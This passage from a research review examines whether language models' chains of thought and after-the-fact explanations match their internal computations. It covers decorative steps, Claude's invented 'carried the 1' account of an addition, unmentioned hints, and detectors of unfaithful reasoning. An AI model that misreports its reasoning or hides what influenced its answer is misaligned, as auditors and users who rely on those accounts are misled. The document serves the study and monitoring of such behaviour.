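N measures whether the answer needs the step, and S measures whether the step can support the answer when earlier steps are unreliable. Suppose the original solution is intact and the probability stays at 0.9 when the check is changed, so N is 0. Suppose also that when the solution is corrupted, the probability is 0.8 with the correct check and 0.1 with a changed one, so S is 0.7. The check then scores 0.35, the average of N and S. Zhao and colleagues call steps with very low scores decorative.

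They scored the chains of eleven open models, the largest with 1.1 trillion parameters. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. The share was about a third for the much larger Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations. Influential and decorative steps alternated within the same chain, so an auditor could not just ignore the beginning or the end.

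Some steps in which a model appears to check its own work were also decorative. Zhao and colleagues report that about 12% of the checking steps in a small Qwen-based reasoning model scored below 0.005, as did 21% in a Nemotron model. Some checks were correct and contained enough information to reach the right answer, but when the researchers altered the earlier steps, the model followed the altered steps instead of the check.

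The scores probably exaggerate how many steps are useless, because the model has to answer right after each step. Early in a long solution, it may give the final answer a probability of only 0.5% even with every step intact. Changing a step can then hardly raise that step's score above 0.005, although the rest of the solution may build on it. This could help explain why later steps scored higher on average. A model that detects a changed number may also rely on other information instead, as GPT-OSS-20B did in the addition experiments of Kang and colleagues. This would lower the score of a step the model normally uses. Zhao and colleagues describe the method as approximate and say it may miss some causal pathways.

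They also offer two results as evidence that low-scoring steps are dispensable. When Nemotron3-Super-120B answered from a shortened chain, removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of its accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. But the remaining steps may contain results from the removed ones, so this doesn't show that the model could have written the solution without the low-scoring steps.

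The other result avoids this problem. Zhao and colleagues trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened chains and then had it solve new problems. On MATH, its average chain shrank from 732 to 488 tokens, while its accuracy stayed at 88%. The model had to produce these shorter solutions itself, so about a third of its usual text wasn't needed to solve the problems. The model may still have used some of that text when it wrote longer chains.

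### How a step can be encoded and have no effect

When a model writes "B = 5", the number 5 enters the hidden states at that token whether or not anything later depends on it. Later tokens can get this information only through attention. In simplified form, an attention head passes on the hidden state h of an earlier token as:

contribution = αWh

Here α is the weight that the later token gives to the earlier one, and W is a matrix that selects what the head passes on. If researchers change h by d and the weights stay the same, the contribution changes by αWd. This change can be close to zero either because α is tiny, meaning the later token barely attends to the earlier one, or because Wd is tiny, meaning the head may pass on other information from the earlier token but not the value. A probe at the earlier token would find the value in both cases.

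A value can also reach the later token without changing the answer if the model gets the same result from the question or from another step. The step that produced the value might become important once the other source fails. The measure S is meant to detect this.

Zhao and colleagues tried to make models use steps they normally ignored. For each layer, they subtracted the average hidden state of decorative steps from that of influential ones, and added the resulting direction to the hidden states of a particular step. For the small Qwen-based model, they chose competition problems it answered correctly even though one step contained an altered number. Adding the direction to that step made the answer wrong in 55% of cases at the best layer, compared with 4% for a random direction. However, they counted any wrong answer as a success, even if it wasn't the one the altered number implied.

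The opposite test gave less clear results. Zhao and colleagues subtracted the direction from altered steps that had misled a model, to see whether the model would ignore those steps and return to the correct answer. This worked in 56% of cases for the Qwen-based model on the same problems, compared with 27% for random directions. For Llama on MATH, it worked in 54% of cases, compared with 48% for random directions, so most of that effect could have come from simply disturbing the model.

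They also applied the direction to correct checks that a model had ignored in favour of earlier mistakes. In the best case, this corrected about 51% of the wrong answers. This is some evidence that the hidden states at those checks already contained usable information that the model had not drawn on. Part of the improvement may again come from simply disturbing the hidden states, since random directions also corrected many wrong answers in the previous test.

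Adding the direction raised attention to the affected tokens by 193% on average, which fits the idea that the model had been giving them too little weight. But increasing the attention directly at a single layer usually had a much smaller effect on the answer. In the Qwen-based model, it made only 6% of the correct answers wrong, while adding the direction made 55% wrong. So more attention at one layer is not enough to explain why a model starts to use a step.

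## Whether explanations given after the answer match what the model did

Researchers can't test an after-the-fact explanation by corrupting its steps, as they do with a chain of thought, because the model has already answered. Instead, they need to compare the explanation with an independent account of the computation. Simple addition is a good place to start, because several research groups have studied in detail how language models do it.

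### Two routes to 95

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. In their attribution graph, two routes lead to this answer in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum:

1. A feature for adding a number near 57 becomes active.
2. It feeds into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60.
3. That feature activates one for sums near 92.

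The other route finds the last digit:

1. A feature for numbers ending in 9 activates one for adding a number that ends in 9.
2. This leads to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which works like an entry in a memorised addition table.
3. That feature activates one for sums ending in 5.

Together, the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so the method gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. It needs no separate carrying step because the estimate is based on the approximate size of both full numbers, including their ones digits.

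The last-digit feature is also active in texts that contain no explicit sum. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year of publication, 1995, which is 36 years after 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 with one for numbers ending in 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model therefore uses such features to choose the last digit, at least in that text.

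They then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. To check that the model hadn't used a different method in this conversation, they traced how it produced 95 there too and found the same set of features as when it was given only the sum.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, where people carry the one. Training also strengthened whatever internal computation led to good predictions, which is how the model learned to add, and neither process requires the explanation to match the method.

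### How firm the contradiction is

The first part of the explanation is partly right, since the graph does contain a step that combines the 6 and the 9. But that step determines only that the sum ends in 5, not that the ones add up to 15. No step in the graph corresponds to carrying a 1 or to adding 3, 5 and 1. The graph is incomplete, however, so a carry could still occur in the part it leaves out.

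Studies of other models show whether a model has to carry digits to add well, but they can't establish what Claude 3.5 Haiku did.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number a as a combination of a straight line and several circles:

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

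C is a matrix fitted to the hidden states. The first term grows steadily with the number, and each pair of cosine and sine gives the number a position on a circle, which repeats every T numbers. For example, 6, 16 and 36 have the same position on the circle with period 10. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a generalised helix.

They propose that models add by rotating these circles like the hands of a clock, and they call this the "Clock" algorithm. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, it has four steps:

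1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. Perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 use them to build the helix for a + b.
4. Perceptrons in layers 19 to 27 turn this helix into the answer.

For 36 + 59, the circle with period 10 has 36 at 216° and 59 at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is one and a half turns and ends at 180°, the position for numbers ending in 5. A person would carry a 1 at this point, but a full turn doesn't change the position on the circle. The tens digit comes from the circle with period 100, where 129.6° and 212.4° add up to 342°, the position of 95.

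To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum and patched in either the original hidden state or only the helix fitted to it. In GPT-J, the original state raised the score of the original answer by up to 8.34, and the helix raised it by up to 7.21. The helix therefore captures most of the information about the number that the model uses, with only nine components.

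The evidence for step 3 is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the perceptrons use identities such as cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), but they couldn't isolate this calculation. They also say the Clock may be only one of several methods a model uses at once. Their account therefore explains how a model could add without carrying, but it doesn't rule out that the model also carries.

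*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examined the calculation more directly and found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that carry out much of the addition. Removing them reduced the model's accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons in that layer's perceptron reduced it only to 86%.

The neurons form groups, each of which adds on a circle with its own period. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article by the company behind the study, illustrates this with 6 + 8. For 36 + 59, the separate sums would be:

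| Period | Remainder of 36 | Remainder of 59 | Remainder of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 20 | 16 | 19 | 15 |
| 50 | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The groups work in parallel, and none passes a 1 to another. The last row alone would identify the answer if the model represented it precisely, but positions on a large circle are hard to tell apart. The smaller circles make the result more precise. When Feucht and colleagues removed only the two neurons that distinguish odd from even sums, probability shifted from the right answer to its neighbours.

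The model uses the same neurons for questions such as which month comes six months after August. It converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14 and converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the hidden state from this question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Even when the model had named the wrong month, copying the state in this way produced the correct sum in 63% of cases.

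This account also has gaps. Feucht and colleagues redirected the model's answers by moving its hidden state around the circles, but they had to make the circles about ten times larger than normal. Goodfire calls the resulting account compelling but incomplete. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the month questions sharpened the same circles, which adds some support.

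The month questions also show how an explanation can be right about one step and doubtful about the next. Suppose Llama explained that August is month 8, that 8 + 6 = 14, and that 14 − 12 = 2, which is February. The sum of 14 would match its hidden states, but the subtraction might not match what the model did. This step is doubtful because Feucht and colleagues did not determine how the model gets from 14 to February, and they found that it couldn't reliably do explicit arithmetic modulo 12.

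### A model that does anticipate the carry

The explanation "carried the 1" may be closer to the truth for some models. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) studied Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write numbers one digit at a time from left to right, and so must write the first digit of a sum before the digits that might produce a carry. Baeumel and colleagues propose that these models look only one column ahead for a carry.

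If t is the sum of the two digits in the next column, the carry from that column must be one of two values:

carry = ⌊t / 10⌋ or ⌊(t + 1) / 10⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, and the added 1 stands for a possible carry from further right. In 147 + 293, the middle digits add up to 13, so the carry is 1 whatever the last digits are, and the first digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. In 147 + 255, the middle digits add up to 9, so the carry could be 0 or 1 depending on the last digits. The proposed heuristic then amounts to a guess, which is wrong half the time.

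Baeumel and colleagues calculate that this heuristic would get the first digit right in 97.4% of cases. Gemma reached 97 to 98% and Mistral 95 to 97%. The calculation treats all sums from 0 to 18 as equally common, so the match between the heuristic's accuracy and the models' is less exact than it looks. With random digits, 10% of pairs add up to 9, and the heuristic would be right in 95% of cases.

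The researchers got better evidence from a more specific test, using five sets of 100 problems with different patterns of carrying. Both models struggled with the first digit of the sum in the two sets where the middle digits added up to 9 and did well in the other three. Just before the models wrote the first digit, probes predicted the last digit with less than 24% accuracy.

In 36 + 59, one column of lookahead is always enough. A model that used this heuristic would see that 6 + 9 produces a carry, write 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 and then write 5. Claude's explanation would describe this method fairly well, except for the order of the steps. The accounts compare as follows:

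| Account | "I added the ones" | "Carried the 1" | "Then added the tens" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku | Partly right, since it combines the last digits | No such step in the graph | Contradicted by the estimate of the whole sum |
| Clock in GPT-J | Partly right, on the circle with period 10 | Unnecessary, but one step remains unexplained | No separate addition of the tens |
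| Addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | Partly right, on the circle with period 10 | No carry between the groups found | No separate addition of the tens |
| One-digit lookahead in Mistral and Gemma | Right in so far as the model checks the ones for a carry | Roughly right | Wrong order, since the tens digit comes first |

The comparison makes it more plausible that Claude added without carrying, since two other models also seem to add this way. It shows that the same explanation can be mostly false for one model and mostly true for another. Even when the explanation is true, the model may only be imitating textbook explanations.

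A more direct test would be to look for a part of the hidden state that represents the carry and change it from 1 to 0. If Claude uses that part, its answer should change from 95 to 85.

The case is also a single transcript, and Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as existence proofs. The transcript shows that a model can misdescribe its own arithmetic, but not how often this happens. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to ask about many sums, vary the wording, and trace how the model computed each answer. Many attribution graphs are hard to interpret, so the sums with interpretable graphs might not be typical.

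### Which hidden information a model can report

A model may be able to describe only some of its computations accurately. Gurnee and colleagues investigated which hidden information reaches a model's reports. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the words a hidden state tends to make a model say. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the model answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" in the hidden state, the model said it had thought of rugby.

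They then tested whether the rest of the hidden state matters for such reports. For each concept, they asked the model to talk about it, recorded the hidden state just before the reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a J-space part, made up of 16 lens directions, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variation in a typical case.

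After scaling both parts to the same size, they repeated the swaps:

| What they swapped | New item among the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| Lens directions for the items' names | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |

Holding the J-space values at their original levels eliminated the remainder's effect. The result in the first row is not surprising, because the lens selects directions by their influence on what the model says. The new finding is that over nine-tenths of the variation in a concept's representation contributed almost nothing to the report.

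In a second experiment, the researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its hidden states and asked what it detected. They added the direction for a concept such as "lightning" while the model read the request. The model named the planted concept in most trials, and only when it was supposed to report it. Planting only the remainder produced few correct reports, even at several times the strength.

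Gurnee and colleagues' swaps on a Spanish passage and on lines of a fixed width had already separated a model's reports from its behaviour. Further questions about the same material show where the division lies:

| What they swapped | Answers that changed | Behaviour that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| "Spanish" for "French" | The name of the language, its word for "hello", the country's currency before the euro | Continuing in Spanish, noticing a French sentence in the passage |
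| Line lengths in the forties for lengths in the sixties | The reported length, the first letter of that number | Where the model broke its lines |

The language results come from eight passages and the line results from eleven. In both, the answers to direct questions reliably changed to match the swap, while the behaviour in the last column, which Gurnee and colleagues call automatic, hardly changed.

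This suggests a rough rule: if a model reaches its answer through a value in J-space, its explanation can draw on the same value. For this reason, a model may be right when it says it thought of a spider before giving the number of legs. If the computation runs outside J-space, the model has to construct a plausible account from the question and the answer.

A model may report one part of a computation accurately and invent another. When a model computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 appeared in the lens one after the other, but they don't show how the model calculated them. The model might therefore correctly report going through 21 and 42 but invent an account of how it added 4 and 17. The invented carry in 36 + 59 fits this pattern, since features for "a sum near 92" or "a sum ending in 5" don't correspond to single words. The pattern is still only a prediction for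 these experiments, because the models were asked for values, not descriptions of their methods.

An accurate report of a value does not show that the value was in reportable form when the model used it. In one test, the model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. The lens showed "adjective" at three places in the passage when the question before it asked which part of speech came next. When the question asked only for the next word, the lens did not show "adjective", although the model still chose an adjective.

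In a transformer, a question that comes after the passage and the answer cannot change the hidden states at earlier tokens, so it cannot add a label to the computation that produced the answer. The model can only read the label from those states, if they contain it, or work it out when asked. In the second case, it may describe the passage correctly and still be wrong about how it chose its answer.

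### Models trained to explain themselves

If models can't describe their computations unaided, training may help. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used the results of interpretability experiments as the correct answers and fine-tuned models to predict them. They set three tasks:

- **Describing a feature.** The explainer received a direction from the hidden states of the model under study and had to say what kind of text activates it. If it responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names".
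- **Predicting a patch.** In the prompt "Paris is the capital of", the researchers replaced some hidden states with those from a prompt about Rome. The explainer had to say whether the answer would change and what the new answer would be.
- **Predicting the effect of a hint.** The model under study answered a multiple-choice question that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". The explainer had to say whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what.

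The last task bears most directly on stated reasoning, because earlier work had found that models often fail to mention such hints even when a hint determines their answer. For the two prediction tasks, Li and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B and counted how often the whole explanation was correct:

| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Effect of a patch | Effect of removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
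| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The researchers chose the questions so that removing the hint would change the model's answer in about half of cases, but the untrained model said it would in only 8.6%. Its low score therefore reflects a strong tendency to deny the influence of hints. Training largely removed this tendency, and the model became better at explaining itself than another model of similar size.

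Li and colleagues interpret this advantage as privileged access, meaning that a model can draw on its own internals in ways that another model can't. On the feature task, where they studied Llama 3.1 8B, the advantage did not require the two models to be identical. On features that were not in the training data, a language model compared the descriptions with reference labels and gave each a score, which the researchers scaled to 100:

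| Explainer of Llama 3.1 8B's features | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after aligning its hidden states | 74.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, without this alignment | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 |
| Copying the label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 40.1 |

Two closely related models did as well as the model itself, and the much larger Llama did better when the researchers first matched its hidden states to those of the smaller one. An explainer seems to benefit from representing information similarly to the model it explains, even when the two are different models. Self-explanation still needed less training data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% of its final score on this measure, compared with 35% for Qwen3-8B.

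The hint task allows a simpler explanation of the self-advantage. The trained explainer is a modified copy of the model under study, so it may work out what it would answer without the hint and give that as its prediction. The prediction would be useful to an auditor, but the explainer would be simulating behaviour rather than reading a record of an earlier computation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense, because they fine-tune the explainer but leave the model it explains unchanged.

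A model trained to match an interpretability tool's results may also learn some of the tool's mistakes. Its explanations then no longer provide an independent check on the tool, so researchers would need to test them with a different method. The reference labels for features do contain errors, and by one automatic measure the trained model's descriptions were slightly better than the labels. Li and colleagues recommend more rigorous checks when much is at stake.

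None of the three tasks asked a model to explain step by step how it solved a problem. This kind of training might teach Claude to describe its two routes to 95, but someone would first have to work out the correct description for many sums. The hint task avoids this difficulty because researchers can find the correct answer by removing the hint and running the model again.

### Asking a model what researchers changed

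Researchers can also be sure of the truth if they alter a computation themselves. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested whether models can report such changes. The main comparison covered eight open models from seven families, none with more than 15 billion parameters. The test takes a question from an existing benchmark and proceeds in four steps:

1. Run the model on the question without any change.
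2. Run it again and alter one internal component, for example by setting part of a hidden state to zero, scaling it or adding noise.
3. Ask the model whether anything changed, how confident it is, where the change was and what kind of thing it affected.
4. Compare its replies with those from control runs.

In sham runs, Ferrara asked the same questions without altering anything, which exposes a model that always reports a change. In other controls, he made random changes, ideally ones that disturbed the output as much as the targeted change did. These changes show whether a model detects only that something is wrong. A separate copy of the model, given only the visible text, shows how much an outside reader could infer.

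No model could tell real changes from sham runs better than chance. Across 11,216 pairs of runs, the AUC was 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.5. With so many pairs, Ferrara could put an upper limit of 0.15 percentage points above guessing on any ability to detect the changes.

That limit mostly concerns Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, because the large set of paired runs comes from these two models. Ferrara used only two questions from each benchmark to compare all eight models, so there is less evidence for the other six. He also matched the random changes properly to the targeted ones in only one model. This would matter more if any model had seemed to succeed, but none passed even the easier comparison with sham runs.

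The hidden states did contain signs of the changes. In the two models with the most data, linear probes detected a change with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. At the last layer before the model replied, the probes made no errors on new cases. Here again, the information was present, but the model's report did not depend on it.

Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no reply in every usable trial, so its AUC for that question was necessarily 0.5. But its stated confidence was lower after real changes, with an AUC of 0.647. A yes-or-no question can therefore miss information that still influences another part of the model's reply.

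The question could be answered. Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 400 kinds of change and 400 sham runs. The fine-tuned copy then correctly identified all 100 real changes and all 100 sham runs in a test with new changes. As in the experiments of Li and colleagues, a modest amount of training enabled a model to report information that it had not previously put into words.

The planted thoughts that Claude could name may have been easier to identify than the changes behind these failures. Gurnee and colleagues planted directions chosen for their link to particular words, while Ferrara's changes often had no obvious name. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may also be better at identifying such changes than small open models. Ferrara cites an earlier experiment in which a large model sometimes noticed a planted concept and occasionally named it, with no false alarms in 100 control runs.

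An artificial disturbance is also an unusual thing to ask a model about. Text written by people contains many explanations of how to add numbers but none of what it's like to have part of a hidden state set to zero. A model that can't report such a disturbance might still accurately report an ordinary intermediate result, such as the spider in the question about legs. And the copy that Ferrara trained to detect disturbances might still say that it carried the 1 when asked how it added two numbers.

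## Automatic detectors of mismatch and how they score against known cases

An automatic detector scores how likely a chain of thought is to be unfaithful, so that researchers don't have to examine every chain by hand. To test these scores, they need chains already known to be faithful or unfaithful, which are hard to get. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) lacks such chains, so it tests only whether existing metrics agree with each other.

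### Known cases without opening the model

*Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) presents BonaFide, a dataset of tasks in which the model's output shows which intermediate computations must have occurred. Researchers can then get known cases from behaviour alone by checking whether the chain of thought reports those computations.

Some of the questions come with a misleading hint. Suppose the right answer to a factual question is 1937, and a fake error message in the prompt suggests 1942. If the model answers 1942, it almost certainly took the year from the message, because it would be unlikely to make the same mistake without it. The chain of thought counts as faithful if it acknowledges the message, and unfaithful if it never mentions the message or attributes the year to invented historical records.

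This works best when the hint is wrong. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) instead gave Llama 3.1 8B hints towards the right answer on problems it had just got wrong. They collected 185 chains in which the model switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. But the model solved 59% of the same questions when asked again without a hint, so many of the switches could have happened by chance.

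BonaFide contains 3,066 chains from 13 tasks and 10 models. Most of the metrics that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested did little better than guessing. The best AUC was 0.70 on whole chains and 0.59 on single steps, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Angdembay and colleagues note that some metrics that alter the chain and observe the answer scored below chance. This is a reason to be cautious about step scores such as those of Ye and colleagues, which also depend on altering the chain.

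### The dispute over unmentioned hints

Hint tests usually count a chain of thought as unfaithful if it leaves out a hint that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava dispute this criterion in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They first reproduced the usual result with three small models. The hints were a Stanford professor's opinion, a label in the question's metadata, or black squares marking an option. In every setting, at least 80% of the chains that ended at the hinted answer did not mention the hint.

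They then applied two other tests to these supposedly unfaithful chains. In one, they replaced the whole chain with "..." and counted the original chain as faithful if the answer changed. In many settings, more than 20% of the chains passed, and in one setting 60% did. In the other, they trained the model to forget one written step at a time and counted the chain as faithful if forgetting any step changed the answer the model gave without a chain. At least half of the testable chains from Llama 3.2 3B passed.

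A chain of thought could pass such tests without showing where its content came from, as with the cosine that Claude 3.5 Haiku derived from its user's answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also suspected that many chains leave out the hint only because they are short summaries. To test this, they generated 128 chains per question and calculated the probability that at least one of k chains mentions the hint:

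faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

n is the number of chains that ended at the hinted answer, c is how many of those mentioned the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. They averaged the result over all questions. For Gemma 3 4B with the professor's hint, the average came close to 0.9 at k = 16. The other two models stayed below 0.5, and using more chains hardly raised the average with the other two hints.

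This is weak evidence that the chains were merely incomplete. If every chain had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 chains would mention it about 89% of the time. Sampling more chains doesn't make each one more likely to mention the hint, and a user normally reads only one. The experiment also used more chains rather than longer ones, so it doesn't directly test whether a lack of space caused the omissions.

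A stronger argument comes from mediation analysis, which separates the influence that passes through the chain of thought from the influence that bypasses it. Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can affect the answer through a chain that never mentions the hint, so such a chain helps produce the answer rather than only justifying one already reached.

A chain of thought may still mislead even if it is part of the computation. Suppose a hint giving a professor's opinion leads a model to invent arguments for option A, and the model then chooses A because of those arguments. If the chain leaves out the hint, it would be unfaithful by the standard of Barez and colleagues, which requires an account to include every critical cause. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that a missing hint is not enough to prove unfaithfulness. That is right if faithfulness means that the model used the steps it wrote,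 but an auditor looking for hidden influences would still want to know about the hint.

### Human labels in FaithCoT-Bench

Most detectors that use internal signals get their known cases from a different source. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected over 1,000 chains from four models on questions about logic, algebra, biomedicine and common misconceptions. Two experts read each question, chain and answer and judged whether the chain was faithful. They discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not resolve.

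The experts could not see the model's computation, so they looked for signs in the text, such as skipped steps, one-sided arguments and unexplained changes of mind. Shen, Wang and colleagues describe these signs as practical substitutes for the real reasoning, which they consider unobservable. The experts' final agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But they could agree about how a text reads and still be wrong about how the model produced it.

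In one published example, a model was asked what "coma" originally stood for. It wrote that the word comes from Greek and means deep sleep, then correctly concluded that "coma" never stood for anything. The annotators labelled this chain of reasoning unfaithful for "overturning previous reasoning without giving any explanation". But the chain doesn't seem to overturn anything, and nothing in it shows whether the model used those steps to reach its answer.

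The benchmark's documentation also contained an error. Each chain has one of four codes, which record whether the annotators considered it faithful and whether its answer is right. Angdembay and colleagues found that the documentation swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. The error was reported on the project's public issue tracker on 9 July 2026, and the maintainers corrected it on 27 July. The labels themselves were not affected, but anyone who used the documentation to separate right from wrong answers would have swapped the two groups.

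### Why wrong answers matter

With the codes the right way round, Angdembay and colleagues counted:

| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 682 | 107 |
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 |

The annotators labelled 45% of the chains with wrong answers as unfaithful, compared with 14% of those with right answers. Chains with wrong answers make up 69% of the unfaithful chains in this release, but 52% in the counts Shen, Wang and colleagues originally published.

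A detector can score well just by recognising wrong answers. Knowing only whether the answer was wrong gave an AUC of about 0.70, which matched or beat every metric that Angdembay and colleagues tested. Only GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, did better. It read the question and the chain of reasoning, without being told the right answer, and reached 0.782.

To remove this advantage, they tested right and wrong answers separately:

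| Signal of unfaithfulness | AUC, right answers | AUC, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Removing steps has little effect on the answer | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Many steps lack support in the earlier text | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| The chain has many steps | 0.622 | 0.547 |
| GPT-4o-mini judges the chain unfaithful | 0.830 | 0.679 |

No metric was detectably better than guessing on wrong answers. On right answers, looking for unsupported steps worked about as well as counting steps, and the removal test was clearly worse than guessing.

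Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer even when steps are missing, so the removal test counts its chain as unfaithful. A rationalisation may lead to its answer only when complete, so the test counts it as faithful. The result could also be evidence against the labels, since the removal test is at least based on the model's behaviour, while the annotators judged only the text.

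### VERITAS: following the lens through the chain

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, present VERITAS, a detector based on the Jacobian lens. It compares the hidden states of a new chain with a pattern that distinguishes known faithful chains from unfaithful ones:

1. The researchers take questions that have both a faithful and an unfaithful chain. They divide each chain into five equal parts and average the hidden states in each part, at every layer.
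2. For each layer and part, they calculate the average difference, Δ = average of (h_faithful − h_unfaithful).
3. They look for words whose lens vectors v point in the same direction as Δ, meaning that cos(v, Δ) is high. These words, such as "text", "provided" and "assess", become the anchors.
4. For a new chain, they measure how closely its hidden states match each anchor. They record where the match is strong, which anchors match, and how the match changes across layers and along the chain.
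5. A simple classifier turns these measurements into a verdict.

Wang, He and colleagues scored VERITAS on the four parts of FaithCoT-Bench and on 1,016 BonaFide chains with misleading hints. Because 87.5% of those BonaFide chains are unfaithful, a detector that always answered "unfaithful" would be 87.5% accurate on them. They therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful chains. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

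Averaged over the five datasets, VERITAS scored 0.749 with Qwen3-4B and 0.737 with Llama 3.1 8B, while the best competing methods scored 0.655 and 0.644. It scored highest on BonaFide, at 0.852 and 0.884, and lowest on biomedical questions, at 0.641 and 0.621. These figures may be slightly too high because they come from whichever combination of measurements had the highest balanced accuracy.

A bigger problem is that VERITAS mostly examines hidden states from models that didn't write the chains. Ten models wrote the BonaFide chains and four wrote those in FaithCoT-Bench, but the researchers ran every finished chain through Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.1 8B. For most chains, the hidden states can therefore show how another model processed the text, but not the computation that produced it.

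Every chain in the BonaFide subset followed the hint, so the label depends on whether the text acknowledges this. VERITAS could do well just by detecting a disclosure that any reader could see. The small language models that Wang, He and colleagues used as judges did poorly at this task, with balanced accuracies of 0.581 and 0.425, but their low scores don't show that the text lacks the information.

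VERITAS also doesn't check whether the hidden states represent the intermediate values that a chain mentions, such as France, or whether the model used those values.

### The circuit-guided discrepancy score

In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) examine Llama 3.1 8B, the model that wrote the chain of thought. They compare two graphs, each with one node per sentence, one meant to represent the model's computation and the other its stated reasoning.

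For the internal graph, they build a small attribution graph for each sentence. To save computing time, they trace only tokens that the model was uncertain about and that would change the sentence or what follows if replaced. A neural network then compresses each attribution graph into a vector. For the external graph, they average the model's hidden states over each sentence at layer 15. In both graphs, links connect each sentence to the next and to later sentences with similar vectors.

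The score s measures how badly the two graphs match, in both their nodes and their links. A chain counts as unfaithful if s exceeds a threshold. However, the researchers train the network that produces the internal vectors, and another that adapts the external ones, on the FaithCoT-Bench labels:

loss = (1 − y) · s + y · max(0, m − s)

The label y is 1 for unfaithful chains and 0 for faithful ones, and m is the mismatch below which training penalizes an unfaithful chain. Training therefore reduces the mismatch between the graphs for chains that annotators considered faithful and increases it for the others. Because the method is trained to produce a larger mismatch in unfaithful chains, that mismatch is not independent evidence that the model's computation differed from its words. The "external" graph also consists of hidden states, which may contain information that is not in the sentences.

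Shen, Tan and colleagues report better results than all the methods they compared. They measured F1, which combines how many of the unfaithful chains a detector finds with how often its warnings are right. But their comparison omits the strongest judge in FaithCoT-Bench, a language model that reads the whole chain. For chains by Llama 3.1 8B, the two sets of published F1 scores are:

| Questions | Circuit-guided score | Judge that reads the chain |
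|---|---|---|
| Logic | 60.8 | 77.7 |
| Common misconceptions | 71.5 | 69.7 |
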